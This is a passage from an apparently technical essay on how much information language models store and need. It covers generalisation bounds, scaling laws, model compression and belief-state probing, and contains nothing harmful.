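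Another result from the study has held up better. On many reasoning benchmarks, newer models match older ones that are several times larger. If the same were true of obscure facts, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points per month. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found a rise of only 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Several alternative analyses in the LessWrong post confirmed this finding for the first version. Better training has apparently let models store skills more compactly, but not isolated facts, as one would expect if those facts have no shorter description.

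In models that consist of many *experts*, only some of which are active for each token, the total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the number in use. This supports the distinction between how many bits the weights hold and how much computation each prediction takes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, models with 32 experts used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each prediction, but their capacity was 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models.

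### Moving facts out of the weights

A model that can search a database doesn't have to store every fact in its weights. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that language models were unreliable on less popular facts and that retrieval succeeded where the models' memory failed. With retrieval, the weights need to hold only the ability to find and use the right entry, but the retrieved text has to fit into the model's working memory.

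A system that uses retrieval still has to store the same amount of information. A million founding years at 9 bits each take up 9 million bits, whether they are in a database or spread over 4.5 million parameters at 2 bits each. But the database can grow without any change to the network, so the number of isolated facts in a source sets a minimum size for the model only if it has to answer from its weights alone.

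## What compression and generalisation bounds say about size

A network large enough to memorise its training examples could fit them perfectly and still fail on new data. *Generalisation bounds* are theorems that limit how much higher a model's error can be on new data than on its training data. Many older bounds grow with the number of parameters, so they guarantee nothing for large networks. Others depend on the network's description length, which can be short even with a billion parameters.

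### The Occam bound

Suppose that a model's loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *training error* is the model's average loss on n training examples, which are independent draws from the source. The *true error* is its expected loss on a new example from the same source. If someone chooses the model before seeing the examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the training error is misleadingly low:

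$$P(\text{true error} > \text{training error} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the probability that the true error is more than 0.02 higher is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000.

This guarantee doesn't cover a trained model, because training picks the model for doing well on these same examples. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a better than even chance that someone gets all ten right, but that person's score is no evidence of ability. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every model that training might have picked, and proving that takes four steps.

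1. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each possible model h a description of L(h) bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. For any code of this kind, the numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ add up to at most 1.
2. Choose an acceptable probability of failure δ, such as 1 per cent, and give each model the share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ of it.
3. Set Hoeffding's limit for each model equal to its share and solve for ε. Models with short descriptions have large shares, so they get a small ε.
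4. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The shares add up to at most δ, so the result holds for all models at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

The outcome is the *Occam bound*:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 100 million and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.06 for a model that compresses to one million bits, so a training error of 5 per cent guarantees a true error of at most 11 per cent. For a model stored as a billion raw parameters of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits in total, the square root is about 7.4. An upper bound of 740 per cent on the error rate is *vacuous*, since every model satisfies it.

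The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. If the billion-parameter network had a million-bit description, its gap would also be at most 0.06. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the description could be up to 2.9 million bits long, or about 0.003 bits per parameter. The choice of δ hardly affects the bound here, because $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 4.6, compared with 693,147 for the million-bit description.

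The best possible L is close to the model's Kolmogorov complexity, and the size of any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a procedure in which one trains a model with any method, measures its training loss and compressed file size, and inserts both into the formula. The coding scheme must not depend on the training data. Otherwise, one could train the network first and then choose a scheme that describes it in one bit.

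If a model has a short description and a low training error, the bound implies that its true error is also low. The converse doesn't hold, since a network whose description is long enough to make the bound vacuous may still predict very well. The bound also doesn't imply that a complex source needs a large model, because it limits only the difference between training error and true error. A program that always guesses heads might take 10 bits, which limits that difference to about 0.0002, yet it is wrong on half the tosses of a fair coin. The arguments about memory and isolated facts in earlier sections apply to the separate question of how large a model must be to reach a low training error.

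A model can have a low true error without having learned the source. If a source follows one rule 99 per cent of the time and a far more complicated one otherwise, a model that contains only the first rule can have an error of 1 per cent and a strong generalisation guarantee.

### Networks that fit random labels

Older bounds depend on the whole class of models that a learner could choose from. The best-known measure of such a class is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way, using two labels. For example, the class of rules that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold and "no" to the rest has a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can give either answer for a single number, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no"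 for the larger. When the number of examples is much larger than the VC dimension, the gap is small for every model in the class.

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed why such bounds fail for neural networks. They trained standard image networks on photographs in ten categories, with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but no method can be expected to get more than about 10 per cent of new random labels right, so the gap between training and test accuracy was about 0.9. With the real labels, the same kinds of network did well on new photographs. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it can't be lower than about 0.9 for either.

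The Occam bound can distinguish the two cases because random labels take many bits to store. A random choice among ten categories carries 3.32 bits, so a network that reproduces random labels for 50,000 photographs needs a description of about 166,000 bits. The bound on its gap is then 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be, since the network has learned nothing general. If a network could fit the real labels with a description of 10,000 bits, its gap would be at most 0.26.

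*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from single models to probability distributions over models. One chooses a prior distribution P over models before seeing the data and a second distribution Q after training. The bound covers the average error of models drawn from Q, and the divergence of Q from P replaces the description length. Suppose that P gives equal probability to $2^{20}$ models and that $2^{10}$ of them fit the data equally well. Specifying one model takes 20 bits, but if Q gives equal probability to all the models that fit well, its divergence from P is only 10 bits. This helps with neural networks because many small changes to the weights make no difference to the predictions.

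*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces these bounds to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s. It also points out that the simplest version reduces to the textbook bound for a whole class of models if the prior treats them all equally. The improvement over the textbook bound therefore comes entirely from favouring some models in advance and then finding that one of them fits.

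The same reasoning applies to adapting a trained model by choosing a prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the bound to the choice of prompt instead of the weights. If the network was trained before the examples were collected, its weights add nothing to the description length, however many there are. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits, which gives a gap of at most 0.33 with 1,000 examples but a vacuous 1.05 with 100. The paper therefore uses more informative priors, which give plausible prompts shorter descriptions.

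### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson argues against the claim in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper, *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, because PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds are decades old and already allow for models that can fit noise. Wilson recommends a large class of models with a *soft preference* for simplicity, so that the learner chooses a complicated model only if the data require it. The standard advice was to keep the class too small to fit noise.

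Wilson's main example is fitting a curve with a polynomial, a sum of terms such as $w_3x^3$. The learner minimises the error on the data plus a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power of x, such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient for $x^{10}$ adds 1,024 times as much to the penalty as a constant term of the same size. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner will fit a straight line, although the higher terms are available. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty, a 15th-order polynomial without one, and a 2nd-order polynomial. On three problems, with various amounts of data, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the better of the other two.

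A polynomial of this kind with 150 terms fits simple and complicated patterns reasonably well, and can pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson also reproduced the results of Zhang and colleagues with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. Models other than neural networks can therefore fit random labels, and a model that can do so may still predict real data well.

Others doubt that theorems of this type can explain generalisation. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed examples in which all the networks that training produces have a low true error, yet a bound that covers all of them at once is still close to 1. Their result concerns bounds that limit the gap between training error and true error in both directions. The Occam bound limits only how far true error can exceed training error, so the result doesn't rule out useful Occam bounds, and researchers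 have since computed some.

I think a more serious objection can't be settled by computing a value. The polynomial's penalty explicitly favours simplicity, while a neural network's preference for simplicity has to come from its architecture and training method.

The Occam bound uses a network's measured compressed size and holds regardless of why the network compresses. The bound isn't needed to check whether a finished network works, because a test on fresh examples is enough. With 10,000 examples, the network's true error is within 0.015 of its test error with 99 per cent confidence, whatever the network's size. The bounds are mainly useful for explaining why networks generalise, but on their own they don't explain why training finds compressible networks.

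### Bounds for language models

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) recounts that Zhou and colleagues used code length in 2019 to bound the error of image classifiers. Such bounds are harder to get for language models, because the tokens in a text depend on each other and the loss has no upper limit. The loss on a token can be arbitrarily large if the model gave that token a probability near zero.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved the first problem by counting each document as one example, and the second by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1 per cent guessing, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits. The drawback is that the square root in the Occam bound has to be multiplied by roughly this range.

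Such a large factor requires extreme compression. Lotfi and colleagues started from random weights, which a short seed can reproduce, and trained only a small set of numbers that determine changes to the weight matrices. The description then consists of these numbers, rounded and compressed, plus a few settings. For a GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters, this gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a bound of 70.76 without the restriction on training.

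The guarantee covers the compressed network, which is a poor language model. Its loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained network, and it often produced ungrammatical sentences. Networks with 354 million to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more compressible and generalise better, but the differences are small and the bounds on the rate of wrong guesses show no trend. Still, the guarantee was no worse for a network with almost seven times as many parameters.

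Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then counted individual tokens as examples. Tokens are not independent, but the difference between each token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, which is all that Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, requires. This raised the number of examples to 9 billion for one dataset and 1.2 trillion for another, so the bounds could allow much longer descriptions of the model. An ordinary trained model could now be compressed enough by *quantising* it, which means rounding each weight to a few bits.

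| Model | Compression | One example is | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | restricted training | a document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 849 million | restricted training | a document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | quantised | a token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | quantised | a token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | a token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
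| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 2 bits per weight | a token | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | a token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These quantised models produce good text, but their bounds get worse with size. At 2 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model's description is ten times as long as the 7-billion-parameter model's, so the square-root term in its bound is about 3.2 times as large. Its lower training loss doesn't make up for this. The trend reflects the compression method and isn't evidence that the larger model predicts new text worse.

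Counting tokens also weakens the theorem's guarantee, which covers new continuations of the contexts in the dataset but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a real test, since most contexts can continue in many ways, especially at the start of a sentence. For GPT-2 models of different sizes, they also estimated the quantity that the theorem bounds and found that it correlated very strongly with performance on other tasks. That is weak support, because any two measures that improve with size will be correlated across models of different sizes.

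Lotfi and colleagues make a more informative comparison by computing the same bound for simple tables that record which token follows each combination of the last k tokens, and for GPT-2 networks that see only the last k tokens.

| Tokens of context | Table, bits per token | GPT-2, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | not computed | 7.6 |

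The table has to list every combination that occurs, so its description soon becomes too long. The network's bound keeps improving, which means the network captures regularities across many combinations in far fewer bits than a list would take. In a related experiment, some networks learned number sequences generated by short formulas, and others learned random sequences of the same numbers. As the weights were rounded more coarsely, the networks lost the random sequences much faster than the formula-generated ones.

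### When larger networks have shorter descriptions

If every weight is encoded in a fixed number of bits, a larger network always has a longer description. *Compute-optimal* training divides a computing budget between parameters and data to get the lowest loss. The usual rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the description length grows in proportion to the amount of data.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied this case with the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They quantised the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model because its quantisation failed. They also proved a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Its main term is proportional to the description length per training token rather than to the square root of that ratio.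 At one bit of description per 100 tokens, for example, the ratio is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1.

In a typical case with 3 bits per weight, the bound on the generalisation gap is about 2.6 bits per token. Added to a training loss of about 2.9, this guarantees a loss of at most about 5.5 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. The bound is therefore far from vacuous, but it is still much larger than the gaps observed in practice. It improved as the models grew because the training loss, the variation in loss and the increase in loss from quantisation all fell. The main term stayed the same because the number of model bits per training token was fixed.

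Finzi and colleagues used prequential coding (described in an earlier section) to test whether the information in a network grows in proportion to its size. Their estimate grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count, so a network with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as much training data would contain only about 10 times as much information, or a tenth as much per token. For the Pythia models, the estimates were still larger than the 4-bit files, and would become smaller only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The method was also not rigorous, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved that the prequential estimate bounds a kind of description length that favours weights the training algorithm tends to produce.

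In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues obtained a rigorous version using the teacher-and-student method from the same earlier section. For compute-optimal language models with up to a billion parameters, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure falls as the models grow. The resulting bounds are better than 4-bit quantisation would give even if rounding did no damage. In one test, networks were trained on 2 billion characters of web text. As their size rose from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the bound fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character, while the bounds from quantisation got worse.

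When Qiu and colleagues compared networks at the same loss, the code got shorter as the parameter count rose about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code. Larger networks learn more from each example, so they need less information from the teacher to reach a given loss. However, they also use more computation to decode the message, and Qiu and colleagues think smaller networks might compress further with more computation. The result therefore doesn't prove that small networks need longer programs.

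The code describes the student, not a normally trained network. Producing the message would be impractical because the encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence between teacher and student, so the experiments only calculate its length. The bound only requires that a code of this length exists. The code also includes information that the student has since forgotten, so the true description may be shorter.

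The same method can detect when a network starts to memorise. On a dataset of 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling over repeated passes, but the code needed to describe the network grew faster than the loss fell, and the guarantee was best after about one pass.

Another approach describes a network by the concepts it uses. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), a simplified model uses P concepts from a pool of m, and there are at most $(em/P)^P$ ways to choose them. Specifying a choice of 1,000 concepts from 100,000 therefore takes about 8,100 bits, which is very little for a language model. To cover the original model, the bound adds the loss caused by simplifying it, so the bound is useful only if the simplified model behaves much like the original.

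None of these results explains why the descriptions are short. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the low complexity from the shape of the training curve, which could have been different.

### Counting the model as part of the message

The total description length of model and data also measures a model's usefulness directly. By this measure, Llama 2 did far worse than gzip on one gigabyte of Wikipedia. If the same compression rates held for more text, Llama 2 would overtake gzip at about 60 gigabytes and the 3.2-million-parameter transformer at about 173 gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the size of the dataset limits how large a model can be and still be useful for compression. Compressing the model's weights with an ordinary file compressor barely changes the calculation, since gzip reduced the weights of a 38-million-parameter transformer only to 92.2 per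 cent of their size.

The best model size for compression differs from the best size for the Occam bound. Suppose there are 100 million independent examples and the loss has a range of 20 bits. Enlarging the model from one million bits to ten million adds 0.09 bits per example to the message, so the larger model gives a shorter total if it lowers the loss by more than that. To improve the Occam bound, it would have to lower the loss by about 2.5 bits. This fits a 2023 result from Lotfi and colleagues, in which the networks with the best total compression were much larger than those with the best bounds on wrong guesses.

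Whether a model's weights should count depends on the purpose. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters that trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5 and 30.3 per cent. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the images about twice as large. A receiver without Chinchilla would need its 140 gigabytes of weights to decode a single gigabyte of images. But a generalisation bound for the images would not count the weights at all if the model was fixed before the images were sampled, as with the network behind a prompt. The weights still count towards how large a predictor must be, because it can't run without them.

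## How loss falls as models grow

Developers can measure how much extra parameters help by training many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and comparing their losses. The losses lie close to a smooth curve, called a *neural scaling law*. The best-known example comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022 to work out how to divide a computing budget between size and data, and built Chinchilla on the result. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, their law is

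$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The *irreducible term* E is the loss the law predicts for an infinitely large model trained on infinitely many tokens. The other two terms are the extra losses from limited model size and limited data.

### Diminishing returns

In the published fit, the parameter term is $406.4/N^{0.34}$, or about 0.35 nats per token at 1 billion parameters, 0.16 at 10 billion and 0.07 at 100 billion (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Every tenfold increase in size divides the term by about 2.2, so it falls by 0.19 nats between 1 and 10 billion parameters but by only 0.09 between 10 and 100 billion.

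The term keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the law contains no size at which a model suddenly matches its source. Some sources do have such a threshold. For example, the loss on the repeated block of coin tosses drops to zero once the predictor's window reaches 1,000 symbols. The average loss of language models shows no such drop over the sizes tested so far. The formula can't produce a sudden drop, so this conclusion depends on how well the formula fits. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues checked the formula on two large sets of training runs. Within the range of the data, it predicted the losses of runs left out of the fit with an average error of about 0.8 per cent.

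### How far to trust the constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original runs from the position and colour of each point in a published graph, then refitted the same formula. Their parameter term is $482/N^{0.348}$, which gives 0.36, 0.16 and 0.07 nats at the same three sizes, close to the values from the 2022 fit.

The other constants changed more. At a trillion tokens, the data term fell from 0.16 to 0.09 nats, and the irreducible term rose from 1.69 to 1.82. One of the lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The program had also produced very narrow error margins. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

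The choice of constants affects comparisons between models. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the original constants, a model a tenth of its size could reach the same loss with roughly 100 trillion tokens. Under the new constants, no amount of data would be enough, because the smaller model's parameter term alone (0.18 nats) is larger than the sum of Chinchilla's parameter and data terms (0.16 nats).

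The sizes of the original models were also in some doubt because their reported parameter counts don't quite match the described architectures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold under three ways of counting parameters.

The formula itself needs some correction. It assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data, but Videau and colleagues found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. They added one constant, k, to allow for this:

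$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

On a set of 404 runs, this reduced the average error for models larger than any in the fit from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. For runs with both more parameters and more data than the fit covered, the error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on one set of just three runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on another set of seven. With unlimited data, the new formula is again a constant plus a power of N, so it also has diminishing returns and no threshold. Videau and colleagues also estimated the slope of the loss without assuming either formula. The slope fell roughly as $N^{-1.3}$, which corresponds to a parameter term with an exponent of about 0.3.

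Extrapolation is much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and searched for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended these fits to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic fit predicted that reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times as much computation as the most optimistic fit did. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, the predictions of two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. So although returns clearly diminish over the measured range, we can't use the law to determine how close a far larger model would come to the source.

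### Theories that derive the exponent from the data

Several theories try to explain why the exponent is so low, and most of them start from the structure of the data. In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan treated a network as fitting a smooth function to data that vary in d independent directions. The derivation is short:

1. N parameters can divide the space of possible inputs into about N cells, each with a width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$.
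2. If the network fits a flat surface within each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width.
3. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as $N^{-4/d}$.

An exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction by training student networks to copy random teacher networks. They varied the dimension by changing the teachers, and the measured exponents followed the formula. For real text, the dimension has to be estimated, and the dimension implied by the theory depends on the fit. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law for language models, from 2020, had no irreducible term and an exponent of about 0.076, which would imply about 53 dimensions.

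Michaud and colleagues (2023) assume instead that a model learns many separate skills and facts, starting with the most common. Suppose the kth most common one is needed with probability proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A model that has learned the first n then lacks what it needs in a share of cases proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so if n is proportional to N, the parameter term has exponent α. The model also needs enough examples to learn rare skills. With D tokens, the number it can learn grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, which gives a data exponent of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. (Dębowski's Santa Fe process follows the same arithmetic, with random bits in place of skills.) The model may learn each skill suddenly, but its total loss still falls smoothly because each skill contributes little.

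For α = 0.34, this theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is close to the original estimate of 0.28 but far from the re-analysis estimate of 0.37 (standard error 0.02). Michaud and colleagues confirmed their predictions on artificial data made up of many small, separate tasks. They also grouped a language model's predictions into apparent skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law that fits the theory.

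Pandey (2024) tested whether the compressibility of text affects its scaling law by training models on artificial languages generated from grammars of varying complexity. He compared the law fitted to each language with how well gzip compressed its text. As the text became harder to compress, the best split of a computing budget shifted from parameters towards data. This shows that the law depends on the data, but gzip can't be a general measure of how much structure a model needs, because fair coin tosses are incompressible and the best predictor for them needs almost no structure. Pandey's result may depend on his languages all coming from the same family, in which complexity and compressibility change together.

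In a 2025 theory based on Kolmogorov complexity, Pan and colleagues treat training as writing a two-part description of the text (the model plus the encoded data). Li explains that they assume text is generated by a process that separates syntax from knowledge and builds on two empirical regularities, Zipf's law for word frequencies and Heaps' law for vocabulary growth. The model first learns syntax, which occurs everywhere, then progressively rarer facts. As in the theory of skills, the long tail of facts produces the power law. The theory also predicts that models will make things up about facts they have no room to store. In the same year, Dziugaite and Roy derived scaling laws from the complexity of the smallest model that predicts the data nearly as well as possible.

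### A theory in which the data hardly matter

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from how transformers work and would be much the same for a wide range of data. They identify three sources of extra loss:

- Training slows down as the predictions become sharper, because the gradients that drive learning shrink. This makes the extra loss fall as the cube root of training time, and therefore roughly as $D^{-1/3}$.
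- A network represents more features than its width m has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. This loss falls as 1/m.
- Layers make similar small corrections, whose errors partly average out. This loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

A transformer of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has $N \approx 12m^2\ell$ parameters. In the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as $N^{1/3}$ and the parameter term of the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. In this theory, the data affect the coefficients A and B but not the exponents.

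Formulas with these fixed exponents fit three families of language models well. But one of the families covers only a narrow range of sizes, and Liu and Gore left out some runs with too little training data. They also count both 0.28 and 0.37 as close to one third, which makes the agreement less impressive.

Exponents fitted to other kinds of data give a rough test of whether the exponents depend on the source. Finzi and colleagues list them for text, video and five versions of image data. The parameter exponents range from 0.26 to 0.43, fairly close to one third. The data exponents range from 0.285 for text to 0.82 for images of 16 by 16 pixels, which is hard to reconcile with a single value. But most of these numbers were converted from older fits, and Liu and Gore's argument requires tokens to be fairly predictable, which may not be true of pixels. For now, the data exponent seems to depend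 on the source, while the parameter exponent may not. If so, we can learn little about how complex language is from a parameter exponent of 0.34.

### How much structure a dataset yields

The same law gives an estimate of epiplexity, the length of the model in the shortest total description of the data. Prequential coding estimates this length as the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. For a very large model, the parameter term disappears, so the loss after u tokens is $E + B/u^{\beta}$. The area under $B/u^{\beta}$ from 0 to D is $BD^{1-\beta}/(1-\beta)$. Subtracting the rectangle below the final loss, which has an area of $BD^{1-\beta}$, leaves

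$$S \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,D^{1-\beta}.$$

With β = 0.28, ten times as much data yields $10^{0.72}$, or about 5.2, times as much structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that with unlimited computation, the best number of training tokens under this method equals the size of the dataset being described. The constants they list and those from the re-analysis give the following values for a trillion tokens.

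| Data | β | Structure in a trillion tokens | Increase with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, original constants | 0.285 | 90 billion bits | 5.2 times |
| Text, re-analysis | 0.366 | 71 billion bits | 4.3 times |
| Video, after compression by a learned encoder | 0.718 | 7.5 billion bits | 1.9 times |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.399 | 5.0 billion bits | 4.0 times |
| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.820 | 3.1 billion bits | 1.5 times |

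By this estimate, a trillion tokens of text contain about 11 gigabytes (90 billion bits) of structure, which is 3 per cent of the total description. The rest is detail that the model can't predict. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, this structure would fit into 25 to 45 billion parameters. The true figure may be several times lower, since prequential estimates usually exceed requential ones.

The derivation also separates the number of parameters from the information in them. For a fixed dataset, as the computing budget grows without limit, the best model size grows in proportion to the budget, but the structure extracted levels off at the value in the table. With small budgets, structure grows roughly as the 0.19th power of computation, so ten times the computation yields only about 1.5 times as much structure.

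The growth rate is uncertain for reasons beyond the value of β. The formula implies a power of 0.63 to 0.72, but in the previous section, the estimated information in compute-optimal networks grew only as the square root of their size, and hence of their training data. Liu and Gore's theory raises a more basic problem. A loss curve that falls slowly has a large area between it and its final value, whatever the cause. If the data term mostly reflects shrinking gradients, some of what the formula counts as structure in the text comes from the training method instead.

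### Smaller models with the same scores

A scaling law describes models built and trained in one way. Better data or methods can change its coefficients, and even modest changes can greatly affect the model size required. If the parameter term is A/N^(1/3), where N is the number of parameters, halving A gives the same value with an eighth of the parameters.

Small models have improved quickly. According to the *densing law*, which Li discusses, the capability that developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. In Li's example, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on standard benchmarks. That tenfold improvement in three years means doubling about every 11 months, which is much slower than the law predicts. Doubling every 3.5 months would give a 1,250-fold improvement, so 56 million parameters would be enough to match the older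 model. Even so, most of the older model's parameters were unnecessary for its benchmark scores. Those scores cover only selected tasks, however, so the smaller model may still be worse at predicting text in general.

Developers can also shrink a model they have already trained. In *distillation*, a small student network learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to every possible token, which carry more information than the one token that came next. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, had 40 per cent fewer parameters than its teacher and kept 97 per cent of its score on a set of language tests.

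*Pruning* removes individual weights. In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT method removed at least half the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters, with little increase in loss. Removing half the weights saves slightly less than half the storage, because the file also has to record which weights remain. One bit per original weight is enough for that record, so for a network with 16-bit weights, the average storage per original weight falls from 16 bits to 9.

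Quantisation also has a limit. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks kept their stored facts at 8 bits per weight but lost most of them at 4. This is roughly as expected if a parameter holds 2 to 4 bits of information, since an imperfect code uses more bits than the information it stores.

All these methods start from a large trained network. They show that a smaller predictor with nearly the same performance exists, but training a small network directly on the data might not find it. Parameter count therefore overstates the capacity needed for prediction more than the capacity needed for training.

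### Whether factual recall keeps pace

Li argues that only some of a model's abilities can be compressed in this way. He divides the parameters into those that store facts, those for skills such as reasoning, and those for language itself. Better methods can shrink the last two groups, but the facts still take up the same number of bits. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters uses 4 billion for facts. If better training halves the other 6 billion, the model shrinks to 7 billion parameters. Another halving brings it to 5.5 billion, but it can't go below 4 billion without losing facts.

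Leading models recall more obscure facts than they used to. Li has long asked new models about Hackergame, an annual computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. But the developers haven't published the sizes of these models, so the improvement could come from more parameters, better training or more text about the contest.

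Comparing models of known size gives clearer evidence. As an earlier section described, scores for a given size hardly rose over time in Li's tests of obscure facts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise reaches 0.33 percentage points per month, equivalent to making models 1.8 times as large each year, whereas the densing law implies a factor of about 11. The data are therefore consistent with slow progress in storing facts, but not with anything close to the rate claimed for other abilities.

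Larger models still recall more facts, but with diminishing returns. Kandpal and colleagues, whom Li cites, found that each tenfold increase in size within one family of models raised accuracy on rare facts by about the same amount. Li attributes this to the long tail of facts on the web, where each further gain comes from facts that appear far less often. Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

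## What trained networks represent when the source is known

Researchers train networks on artificial sources of their own design to study what the networks learn about a source, which scaling laws do not show. They cannot check this directly with human text because nobody has a full description of the process that produces it. For an artificial source, they can calculate the lowest possible loss. They can also work out what information an ideal predictor would hold in memory after any sequence, and look for that information inside the network.

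### Finding belief states in a network

An ideal predictor holds a belief state (the probabilities of the source's hidden states). For example, a source might emit a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeat these three steps endlessly. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. A first symbol of 0 can come from the fixed 0 (probability 1/3) or from the random bit (probability 1/6), so the observer now gives the fixed 0 a probability of 2/3. If a 1 comes next, the observer is certain of the position, because a 0 always follows the random bit.

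Different belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol. After 01, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is always 0. After 10, the next symbol has the same odds, but if it is 0, the one after it is always 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers hold such beliefs. The *residual stream* is the running list of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The test works as follows:

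1. Train a network on data from the source, only to predict the next symbol.
2. Run it on every possible input sequence and record its residual stream.
3. Calculate the ideal predictor's belief state for each sequence.
4. Use linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that come closest to the belief probabilities.

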